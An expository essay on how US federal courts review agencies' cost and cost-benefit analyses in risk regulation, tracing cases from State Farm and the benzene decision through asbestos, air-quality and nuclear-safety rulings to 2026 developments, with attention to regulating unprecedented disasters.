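# Cost and economic-analysis requirements in court review of risk regulation

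## How a federal court reviews an agency's costs and benefits

Federal agencies in the United States write most of the detailed rules that limit dangers such as toxic chemicals, unsafe cars and reckless banking. Firms that must obey a rule can ask a federal court to overturn it, and they often complain that the agency ignored or miscalculated what the rule would cost. Courts have worked out the law on such complaints mostly in cases about familiar harms, where the agency has data from accident records or medical studies. It is less clear what an agency must show about cost before it regulates a disaster that has never happened, such as a successful attack on a nuclear reactor or a catastrophe caused by one of the most capable AI models. Such a disaster is unlikely in any one year but would do very great harm, and there is no record from which to estimate how often it will happen.

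### Making a rule and challenging it

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so every rule starts from a statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have added substantially to these requirements, as the law professor Richard Pierce recounts in The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026). The proposal must foreshadow the final rule and disclose the data behind it, and the final statement must respond to significant criticism. These additions matter a great deal in cost disputes, because a trade association that expects to sue will put its own cost study into the comments, and an agency that leaves the study unanswered gives the association an argument to use in court.

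The opponent then files a petition for review, often directly in a federal court of appeals. The judges read the record (the proposal, the comments, the studies and the agency's explanation) and hear no witnesses. If the agency loses, the usual remedy is vacatur, an order cancelling the rule. A court can instead remand without vacatur, which leaves the rule in force while the agency corrects its reasoning. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears much of this litigation, decides between the two by weighing how serious the flaw is against the disruption that vacatur would cause.

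### The test of reasoning

The APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" but does not define either word. The leading interpretation comes from a case about seatbelts. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to install passive restraints, meaning airbags or belts that close around the occupant automatically. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and occupants could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant increase in belt use. It considered about $1 billion an unreasonable cost for such an uncertain benefit and withdrew the requirement. Insurance companies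 sued.

Writing for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White held that the agency's withdrawal of its rule was arbitrary and capricious. Under his test, a rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, but they require a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made."

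NHTSA's plainest failure concerned airbags. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have required airbags alone, but it did not discuss that option in its rulemaking statement. The Court found the question of belts closer. When NHTSA withdrew the requirement, it said it could not count on belt use rising by even five percentage points. The lower court rejected that finding because it saw no evidence that the rise would fall short of 13 points, the level at which the standard would justify its cost. White accepted that the data often don't settle a question, and that officials must then use judgment to move from the facts and probabilities in the record to a policy. But an agency cannot merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". For one thing, NHTSA had not considered inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps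 working. Four justices disagreed on this part and thought the agency's explanation adequate, "while by no means a model."

White also wrote that NHTSA was right to consider costs as well as benefits, and that the same test applies whether an agency imposes a rule or withdraws one. The agency must give a reasoned explanation for either decision, even when the evidence is uncertain. An agency that has never acted on a danger may not have to explain itself as fully. The case offers limited guidance on unprecedented disasters, because White could start from the accepted fact that seat belts save lives when worn. An agency worried about something that has never happened has no such starting point, and *State Farm* leaves open how much evidence it needs instead.

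An agency must also explain its decision when it acts, a rule that comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC approved a plan under which those shares, unlike everyone else's, would not convert into stock of the new company. It relied on principles that it believed courts of equity applied to people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that the courts' decisions supported no such principle. The SEC then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the result. The Court refused to uphold the order on that basis because the SEC had not relied on it when it acted. Applied to costs, *Chenery* means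 that an agency must have its estimate, or its reason for not having one, in the record on the day it acts, because its lawyers cannot supply a missing estimate in court.

An agency that loses on these grounds can try again with better reasons, but in practice the loss can end the rule. After *Chenery*, the SEC reached the same result with a new rationale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. After *State Farm*, according to a later Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new standard that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986. But Kraus and Raso's *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* found that, as of 2012, the SEC had not re-proposed any of the rules that courts had struck down for defects in a required economic analysis.

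Under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous accepted any permissible reading by the agency. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the statute means. Courts still review the agency's reasoning under *State Farm*, but they should do so only after confirming that the agency had legal authority to act, as Bolinder (2026) stresses in a Georgetown law journal.

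Pierce is less sure that *State Farm* will last in its present form, because the Supreme Court's majority prefers to stay close to statutory text, and the APA's text requires much less than courts now demand. This is a forecast, but the Court reaffirmed the duty to give reasons in *Loper Bright* and again in 2025, which is evidence against it. If the forecast proved right, challenges that depend on the quality of an agency's reasoning would be weakened most. Agencies would still have to study costs where Congress has ordered them to.

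### Four routes by which a cost duty reaches a court

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024), the APA does not explicitly require cost-benefit analysis, which compares all of a rule's expected gains and losses, in money where possible. A challenger who argues that an agency had to do this analysis must therefore find the requirement elsewhere.

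An agency's duty to analyze costs and benefits is firmest when a statute requires the analysis. Cecot and Viscusi (2015), in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give the federal pesticide law as an example. A 1996 statute requires the SEC to consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and capital formation. Kraus and Raso report that, as of 2012, every challenge alleging that the SEC had failed to do this properly had succeeded. An agency under such a statute can argue only that its analysis was adequate. Congress can also forbid an agency to weigh costs.

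Many statutes neither require nor forbid an agency to consider costs, and use a broad word such as "appropriate". A challenger can then argue that a regulation is not appropriate if the agency ignored its cost, the argument that prevailed in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). After *Loper Bright*, judges decide how much such a word requires of the agency.

An agency also takes on this duty when it publishes and relies on an analysis that no statute required. *State Farm* applies to that analysis as it does to any other part of the agency's reasoning. The standard wording comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Nat'l Ass'n of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), which warned that "a serious flaw undermining that analysis can render the rule unreasonable." Trade associations had challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decision to end an exemption for renovation work that disturbs lead paint in owner-occupied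 homes where no young children or pregnant women lived. EPA won, so the court gave this warning without finding a fatal flaw. In 1985, the same court had said it would hesitate to overturn a very complex rule because of one apparently wrong figure.

Cecot and Viscusi collected thirty-eight appellate decisions in which judges examined an agency's cost-benefit analysis. The court approved the analysis in full in almost 60 percent of them and criticised at least part of it in about 40 percent. These percentages are rough, because the sample came from database searches and leaves out district courts. A court that criticised an analysis also did not necessarily strike down the rule. They found that the strictness of review varied from case to case, which makes it hard for an agency to know how much analysis will be enough.

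A firm's remaining option is to rely on the agency's own guidance. Many agencies publish manuals or policy statements on how they will assess risks and costs. An agency may change such a policy, but under *State Farm* it must give a reasoned analysis for the change. A firm that can show an unexplained departure has a case even where the statute doesn't mention cost. The insurer MetLife made this type of argument against the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can designate non-bank financial companies as threats to US financial stability. Kraus and Raso urged the SEC to define its own analytical duties partly because courts would then defer to the definition. *Loper Bright* has removed that incentive, but a court may still hold the agency to its own words.

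### White House orders and their limits in court

Agencies produce most of their cost-benefit analysis because presidents have required it. Ronald Reagan made it compulsory for major rules in 1981. Executive Order 12866, which the Clinton White House issued in 1993, still governs the process. It requires agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, for review before publication. For the largest rules, the agency must quantify costs and benefits "to the extent feasible", and it should adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs. The order states that some effects are difficult to quantify, so it does not require a number in every case.

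A firm cannot sue an agency for disobeying the order. Under section 10, the order is for the internal management of the government and creates no right enforceable in court. The President and OIRA enforce it, for instance by returning a weak draft to the agency. But section 10 leaves all other judicial review unchanged, and an analysis written for OIRA becomes part of the record that judges read. Kraus and Raso thought in 2012 that courts had rarely looked at these analyses. Cecot and Viscusi's later, wider search suggests otherwise. More than half of their cases involved the EPA or the Department of Transportation, both subject to the order, and judges sometimes used an analysis as evidence for or against a rule even when the agency had not relied on it.

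For decades, independent agencies such as the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were exempt from review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). These agencies must now submit significant rules to OIRA, except those concerning the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, told them to comply fully by 21 April 2025 and to expect reviews of up to 90 days. Rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more require the fullest analysis. That is half the threshold President Biden set in 2023.

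OIRA has begun reviewing these agencies' rules. In May 2025 it finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now submit guidance as well as rules. Five SEC rules were awaiting review in September 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *White House Review of SEC Rules Draws Mixed Reactions* (2026). Order 14215, like its predecessor, creates no right that a firm can enforce. But it will probably affect court review indirectly, because more of these agencies' rules will have a full cost-benefit analysis in the record, which gives challengers more to attack.

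### The parts of a cost-benefit analysis

Suppose that metal presses in small workshops kill five workers a year, and an agency is considering requiring a guard on every press. Because some owners are already replacing old presses, the agency predicts that deaths will fall to four a year without the rule. That prediction is the baseline. Guards would reduce deaths to two a year, so the rule would prevent two deaths a year. If the agency measured from the current five instead, it would credit the rule with preventing three deaths, one of which would have been prevented anyway.

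To compare those two lives with the cost of the guards, the agency uses the value of a statistical life, a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 workers would each give up $100 a year to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. At that value, the guards are worth $20 million a year. Agencies call it quantifying when they put an effect in numbers, here two deaths, and monetising when they convert those numbers to dollars. Cecot and Viscusi note that the dollar value varies between agencies and even within them. The practice is also currently disputed. In a January 2026 rule on emissions from combustion turbines, the EPA departed from its long-standing practice of comparing the cost of controls with the dollar value of the health damage they avoid. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits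 Math* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the reaction as outrage.

The agency next discounts future sums, because people value a dollar later at less than a dollar now. Suppose the guards cost $150 million today and provide $20 million in benefits each year for ten years. The benefits total $200 million, but they are worth about $171 million today at a discount rate of 3 percent and about $140 million at 7 percent. They exceed the cost at the lower rate but not at the higher one, even though the number of workers saved is the same. Under Clark's guidance, which follows the budget office's manual on such analysis, Circular A-4, agencies should show results at both rates.

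The last element is expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The guard's figure of two deaths a year is already an average, with none in some years and five in others. The agency can trust that average because it has years of accident reports. Suppose the rule instead required a safety valve to prevent an explosion that would kill 2,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is again two deaths a year, and the benefit is again $20 million. But no such explosion has ever occurred, and the 1 in 1,000 is someone's estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the valve is worth $2 million a year, and if it is 1 in 100, the valve is worth $200 million. An agency can use break-even analysis to calculate how likely the explosion would have to be for the valve to pay for itself, but someone must still judge whether the real probability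 is above or below that figure. A court can check the agency's figure for the guard against the accident reports, but for the valve it has only the agency's reasons for choosing one probability over another.

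## Whether cost may count at all: the workplace, asbestos and air-quality cases, 1980 to 2009

Before judges can criticise an agency's estimate of costs and benefits, they must decide whether the statute lets the agency compare the two. In the 1980s EPA studied fifteen of its own regulations and found that statutes had let it fully consider its benefit-cost analysis for only six. The leading cases each depended on a few words in the relevant statute.

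### Benzene and the significant-risk threshold

Benzene is an industrial solvent and an ingredient of motor fuel, and workers who breathe large amounts of it can develop leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted exposure from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had strong evidence of harm well above 10 parts per million but very little evidence of harm below that level. Only one study suggested extra leukemia at low exposures. It found three leukemia deaths among 594 Dow Chemical workers, when 0.2 would be expected, but the researchers did not consider this proof because all three workers had probably worked with other suspect chemicals.

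OSHA relied instead on a general policy for carcinogens. Unless someone proved that a safe level existed, it assumed that any exposure carried some risk and set the limit as low as industry could bear. It based this duty on section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires it to protect every employee from material harm by toxic substances "to the extent feasible". OSHA estimated that the new limit would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. Employers would have to invest about $266 million, then spend up to $205 million in the first year and about $34 million in each later year. In the refineries that produced benzene, the limit would cost $82,000 for each of 300 workers. An industry witness calculated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that figure, saying the data were too poor for anyone to calculate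 how many cases a given exposure would cause.

The Supreme Court struck down the limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, relied on section 3(8) of the same Act, which defines a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, so OSHA must first find that workers face a "significant risk" that the new standard would reduce. OSHA had made no such finding, and it could not require industry to prove that a safe level existed. The plurality left open whether OSHA must also weigh benefits against costs once it has found a significant risk.

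Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk. But a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapour significant and act on it. He added that the threshold is "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA need not calculate an exact probability, and it may make assumptions that err towards protection if reputable scientists support them.

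Only four justices accepted the threshold, and one of them, Lewis Powell, did not join the passage containing the illustrations. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit on a different ground, that Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to OSHA. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, called the threshold a fabrication. But a majority of the Court applied the threshold a year later, and OSHA has followed it since. In 1987 the agency adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

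### A significant risk without frequency data

The two illustrations differ by a factor of a million, but both give the risk to one person and leave out how many people face it. If 200 million people each drank one glass of that chlorinated water a day, they would drink 73 billion glasses a year, and about 73 people would die each year as a result. The contrast between individual risk and total deaths can be even greater in a disaster, where each person's chance of dying may be tiny but the possible number of deaths is enormous. The plurality left the agency to decide, in the first instance, what counts as significant, but did not address whether the agency may consider the total number of deaths.

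Stevens also placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that benzene at 10 parts per million presents a significant risk. This means that the risk is probably large enough to matter, not that any given worker will probably fall ill. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a new technology carries a 1 in 100 risk of a fatal accident, and a 60 percent chance that the risk is negligible. The average risk is then about 1 in 250, four times the level that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. But the risk is more likely than not negligible, so on a literal reading the agency loses. This is a serious problem for regulating by expected value, though only three justices joined the passage and it interprets one workplace statute.

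Powell thought the statute did not require OSHA to quantify the risk in every case. The agency could find a significant hazard from the weight of expert opinion, but only if substantial evidence showed that no known method could produce a reasonable estimate. Marshall pointed out that a majority of the justices therefore rejected the idea that OSHA is powerless whenever it cannot quantify a risk. The benzene experts, however, were extrapolating from known deaths at high doses. Experts on an unprecedented disaster would have only tests, models and perhaps near misses, and none of the opinions settles how much weight that evidence would carry.

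Stevens also suggested that OSHA could guard against setting a limit too loosely by testing workers exposed below it and tightening it if the results were bad. This approach makes sense for a disease that appears in one worker after another over many years, but it is much less useful when a disaster may be the first clear evidence of danger.

An agency has an easier task if Congress has told it to act on possible harm. Under the Superfund law on contaminated sites, EPA may list substances that "may present substantial danger". In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld its listing of two persistent industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. The law firm Stinson reports that the judges refused to require a finding that a release *would* cause harm, because requiring such certainty would "legislatively paralyze" the statute. They also rejected objections to EPA's cost-benefit analysis. Jaffe (2026),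 in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, calls the ruling an unqualified affirmation of that authority. That probably overstates the ruling's reach for dangers known mainly from theory. According to another firm, Pillsbury, the court required a risk that is serious and real, not merely hypothetical, and EPA had an extensive scientific record on both chemicals.

### Cotton dust and the word "feasible"

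Within a year, the Supreme Court took up the question that the benzene plurality had left open, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). OSHA had limited cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, a lung disease that can disable mill workers, at an estimated cost to industry of $656.5 million. Textile manufacturers argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits. The Court rejected the argument by five votes to three.

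Justice William Brennan used the dictionary definition of "feasible", "capable of being done", and read section 6(b)(5) to require as much protection as industry can technically achieve and economically survive. On this reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health ahead of everything except feasibility. If OSHA did its own weighing and chose a weaker standard, it would override Congress's choice. Brennan also observed that Congress says so plainly when it wants costs compared with benefits, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which authorised projects whose benefits exceed their estimated costs. The manufacturers cited "reasonably necessary or appropriate", the general phrase from the benzene case, but Brennan concluded that it could not override the more specific instruction in section 6(b)(5).

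OSHA had also done better on the threshold question. It had a study showing at least mild byssinosis in about 25 percent of workers at 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre and about 13 percent at 200. Brennan found it hard to imagine what more the agency could have done to satisfy the benzene decision.

A feasibility standard would help an agency that fears an unprecedented disaster, because the agency would not have to put a dollar value on the deaths it hoped to prevent. It would still need a sound estimate of compliance costs to show that the industry could bear them. It would also first have to establish a significant risk, which is the harder task when no such disaster has happened yet.

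### The asbestos ban and its numbers

EPA faced a much more demanding statute when it tried to ban asbestos. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let it restrict a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk", but only by "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect adequately against it. In 1989, after a dispute with the White House budget office over cost-benefit analysis (Rothschild 2024), EPA ordered a staged ban on most asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

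In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit cancelled most of EPA's asbestos ban, though nobody disputed that asbestos kills. Judge Jerry Smith faulted EPA first for comparing a complete ban only with no further regulation and skipping the measures in between. Without figures for those measures, EPA could not show that a ban was the least burdensome adequate choice. He also found that EPA had not properly examined whether substitutes, such as other materials for car brakes, would cause deaths.

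Smith held that because EPA had discounted future costs, it must also discount future lives saved, or the comparison would be skewed. EPA had also discounted from the wrong date. It counted the benefit from the time of exposure instead of the time of injury, although asbestos diseases can appear decades after exposure. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a death prevented thirty years from now counts as about 0.4 of a death prevented today, so the choice of date can more than double the apparent benefit.

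The results for single products looked worse than the total. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Smith wrote that EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review was meaningless. He noted that over the same thirteen years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as EPA expected to save by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

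EPA argued that the ban would save more lives after 2000, the year its calculation stopped, and classed those lives as "unquantified benefits". The court refused to let unquantified benefits serve as a "trump card" that could justify any cost. They could tip the balance in a close case but could not make up for a very large gap between costs and benefits. This is the most threatening part of the opinion for a rule against an unprecedented disaster, where most of the benefit may be unquantified. But EPA's mistake was narrower, because it could have counted the later lives and chose too short a period. The court accepted that benefits may still be considered if an agency cannot quantify them after its best attempt.

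Nakayama (1992) praised the decision as an example of how judicial review can prevent wasteful regulation. Critics objected that the decision made EPA's burden of proof too heavy, and for the next quarter century EPA rarely used its power to ban existing chemicals.

Congress responded in 2016 by deleting the "least burdensome" requirement and telling EPA to decide, without considering cost, whether a risk is unreasonable. If it is, EPA must regulate "to the extent necessary" to remove the risk. But when EPA chooses among restrictions, it must consider, as far as practicable, the costs, benefits and cost-effectiveness of its rule and of alternatives.

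EPA used the amended law in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. In the Fifth Circuit, chemical trade associations argued that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* reported that Olin, one of the few American companies to have used the material, had dropped its suit and was asking EPA for two more years to comply. The government's lawyer defended the ban at the hearing in June 2026, telling the judges that if EPA cannot ban asbestos, it is unclear when it could ban any chemical, according to ADAO (2026), a campaign group that took part in the case.

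The judges did not reach that question. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided on 19 November, Judge Kurt Engelhardt dismissed every challenge because no petitioner had properly shown that the rule injured it or its members. The ban remains in force, though in early December the losing parties still had time to seek a rehearing. In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, Gelman (2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to outlast an appellate challenge, but the dismissal does not show that EPA's analysis would have survived review.

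In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, explains that EPA had to find an unreasonable risk for each use, not for the chemical as a whole. The court also found no adequate support for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, and it questioned why the remaining uses needed a limit of 2 parts per million when OSHA's was 25. TSCA requires "substantial evidence" for such findings, which Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, describes as a more rigorous test than ordinary review under the APA. Engelhardt expressly declined to discuss what *East Fork* means for later cases. Congress removed the cost test that defeated the 1989 ban, but challengers can still attack the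 finding of risk.

### Air quality and cooling water

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national air-quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". When EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, business groups argued that it should have considered cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that EPA could not consider cost in setting these standards. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". He reasoned that cost is so important, and so likely to weaken a health standard, that Congress would have mentioned it clearly if it had wanted EPA to consider it.

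*Whitman* did not require EPA to eliminate all risk. Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and Justice Stephen Breyer added in a concurrence that EPA may consider which risks people ordinarily tolerate. States can consider cost when they plan how to meet a standard. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld tighter air-quality limits on soot and, as Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports, refused the Trump administration's request to cancel them. Industry groups and 25 states have since asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court*.

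Eight years after *Whitman*, Scalia reached the opposite result under the Clean Water Act. Power plants kill large numbers of fish when they draw in water for cooling. The Act requires intake structures to reflect "the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". EPA declined to order existing plants to install closed-cycle cooling, which recirculates water and would have cost at least $3.5 billion a year. It chose less protective measures costing $389 million and allowed exceptions where a plant's costs would be significantly greater than the benefits. Environmental groups argued that the Act did not permit EPA to compare costs with benefits.

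In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) the Court sided with EPA. Scalia thought the "best" technology could be the one that produces a benefit most efficiently, and that "minimizing" need not mean the greatest possible reduction. The Act did not mention cost-benefit analysis, and he took this to mean that EPA could decide whether to use it. EPA had valued the measurable benefits at $83 million a year, less than a quarter of the cost, and could not put a value on the rest. Scalia treated the gap as evidence that EPA had not required benefits to equal costs. No one was asking the Court to strike down the rule as too expensive, so *Entergy* does not establish that a rule with such a gap would survive an industry challenge.

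In *Entergy*, Scalia also relied on *Chevron*, asking only whether EPA's reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright* left the results of such earlier cases in place, but judges can no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading when a new statute is silent on cost. The Court faced a related problem in *Michigan v. EPA* with the phrase "appropriate and necessary." Courts have read the nuclear standard of "adequate protection" to exclude cost.

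| Statutory phrase | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "reasonably necessary or appropriate" | Benzene (1980) | OSHA must first find a significant risk; the plurality left cost-benefit balancing undecided |
| "to the extent feasible" | Cotton dust (1981) | Cost matters only to whether industry can comply; no balancing against benefits |
| "unreasonable risk" and "least burdensome requirements" | *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991) | EPA must compare costs and benefits, including those of milder measures; Congress changed the test in 2016 |
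| "requisite to protect the public health" | *Whitman* (2001) | EPA may not consider cost when it sets the standard |
| "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" | *Entergy* (2009) | EPA may compare costs and benefits but need not |

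## Very unlikely disasters in court: reactors, sabotage and gas trains, 1983 to 2025

Much of the American case law on rare and enormous accidents comes from nuclear power. A severe reactor accident could harm millions of people, but too few have happened to show how often to expect one. The challengers in these cases were mostly citizens' groups and states that thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, was taking too little care. Judges therefore ruled mostly on how seriously an agency must take an improbable disaster, and much less often on how much it can make an industry spend to prevent one.

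### A safety standard that ignores cost

The main ruling on cost concerns two provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and section 161 lets it impose further measures to "minimize danger to life or property". In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on backfitting, which means ordering changes at plants that are already licensed. Under the rule, it would order a change only if the change made the plant substantially safer and the gain justified the cost. Changes needed for adequate protection were exempt from this test, but the NRC said it would still consider cost whenever it revised its view of what adequate protection meant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never allows the NRC to consider cost in ordering a backfit.

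Judge Abner Mikva (1987), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, rejected that argument but vacated the rule. He read the Act as creating two tiers of safety. The Commission must decide what adequate protection requires, and enforce it, without considering cost. It may also order safety measures beyond that level, and can apply a strict cost-benefit test to them. Like Brennan in the cotton-dust case, he observed that Congress knew how to mention cost when it wanted an agency to consider it. He reached this reading without deferring to the Commission, so the end of *Chevron* deference does little to undermine it.

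Suppose engineers discover that a cooling pump fails more often than they had believed. If the Commission concludes that plants with this pump do not adequately protect the public, it must order a replacement regardless of cost. If it concludes that the plants are safe enough but a better pump would make them safer, it can consider whether the improvement is worth the money. The Act does not define "adequate", and Mikva accepted that the standard allows some risk, citing the benzene plurality. A Commission that thought a measure too expensive could therefore conclude that plants were adequately safe without it, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that cost had influenced the decision.

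Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the Commission could consider cost when it went beyond adequate protection. Without that power, he wrote, the Commission would have to require a device everywhere or nowhere, even if it was cheap to build into new reactors but very expensive to add to old ones. But he thought the court did not need to decide whether cost could count in setting adequate protection, since the Commission had not claimed that it could. A complete ban on considering cost would make the Act a virtual "suicide pact", he wrote, if an energy shortage were so severe that closing reactors would kill more people than a costly safety measure could save.

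The Commission rewrote its rule to follow the two tiers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). Under the NRC's backfitting guidelines, staff must show that the cost of a substantial safety improvement is justified, unless the change is needed for adequate protection or compliance with existing requirements.

### The duty to study a possible disaster

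Most of the other cases arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970. It requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that expects no significant effect can write a shorter environmental assessment instead. The agency must take what judges call a "hard look" at the consequences and disclose them, but NEPA does not forbid harmful projects.

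The Supreme Court applied this duty to nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drawn up a table of the environmental effects of making reactor fuel and disposing of it, for use in licensing every plant. The Commission assumed that the most dangerous waste would never escape once sealed underground, although no permanent repository existed. It acknowledged that water might reach the waste after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion, but thought a repository in salt beds would probably contain the waste.

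All eight participating justices upheld the zero-release assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons. First, the Commission had made the assumption only for licensing individual plants, and it was running separate programmes to choose a disposal method and a site. Second, the table as a whole probably overstated the harm, because it also assumed that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository closed. Third, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential".

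This deference helped an agency that predicted no harm. In principle it should also help one that predicts a grave danger, because O'Connor based it on the scientific difficulty of the prediction. But the Commission had compiled an unusually good record. It had disclosed the uncertainties, and its staff had modelled how contaminated water would travel from a failed repository. No party seriously disputed that zero release was the most likely outcome. A firm fighting an expensive rule would almost certainly dispute the agency's view of what was likely.

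### When a risk is too remote

NEPA does not require an agency to study effects that are "remote and speculative", but it is hard to decide when a disaster is improbable enough to qualify. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975), opponents of a nuclear plant stressed the damage that the worst type of accident would do and accused the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, of considering only its probability. The D.C. Circuit held that neither probability nor damage alone measures risk, and it accepted the agency's general discussion of both.

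After part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require study of severe accidents. But it refused to consider, plant by plant, design features that might limit the damage. It relied on a policy statement that existing plants posed "no undue risk". Citizens challenged that refusal in the case of the Limerick plant, twenty-five miles from Philadelphia. In court, the NRC's lawyers argued that a severe accident was too remote and speculative to require study.

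Judge Edward Becker, writing for the Third Circuit in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), rejected the argument because the Commission had never made that finding. Under *Chenery*, its lawyers could not make the finding afterwards. He also doubted that the Commission could have justified it, since it was spending $50 million on research into severe accidents and requiring evacuation plans. One general statement also could not cover every plant. About seven million people were expected to live within fifty miles of Limerick by 2000, so an accident there would do more harm than the same accident in a remote area.

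Whether an accident seems remote also depends on the number of plants and years considered. The NRC's goal was to keep the chance of a large core melt below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If a hundred reactors each barely met that goal for forty years, the chance of at least one such melt would be about one in three.

The D.C. Circuit set out the relation between probability and consequence most clearly in a case about used reactor fuel. Plants keep this fuel in pools of water. In 2010 the NRC found that they could do so safely for sixty years after their licences expired, instead of thirty, and that a permanent repository would be available "when necessary". Four states, an Indian community and environmental groups challenged both findings.

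In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), Chief Judge David Sentelle vacated the Commission's decision. The Commission had "reasonable assurance" that a repository would open, but that did not make the chance of failure remote, and it had not studied what would happen if none ever opened. It had also examined the probability of a fire in a storage pool but not the consequences. Sentelle held that an agency may skip the consequences only if the risk is so remote that its effective probability is zero, and that otherwise it "must put the weights on both sides of the scale".

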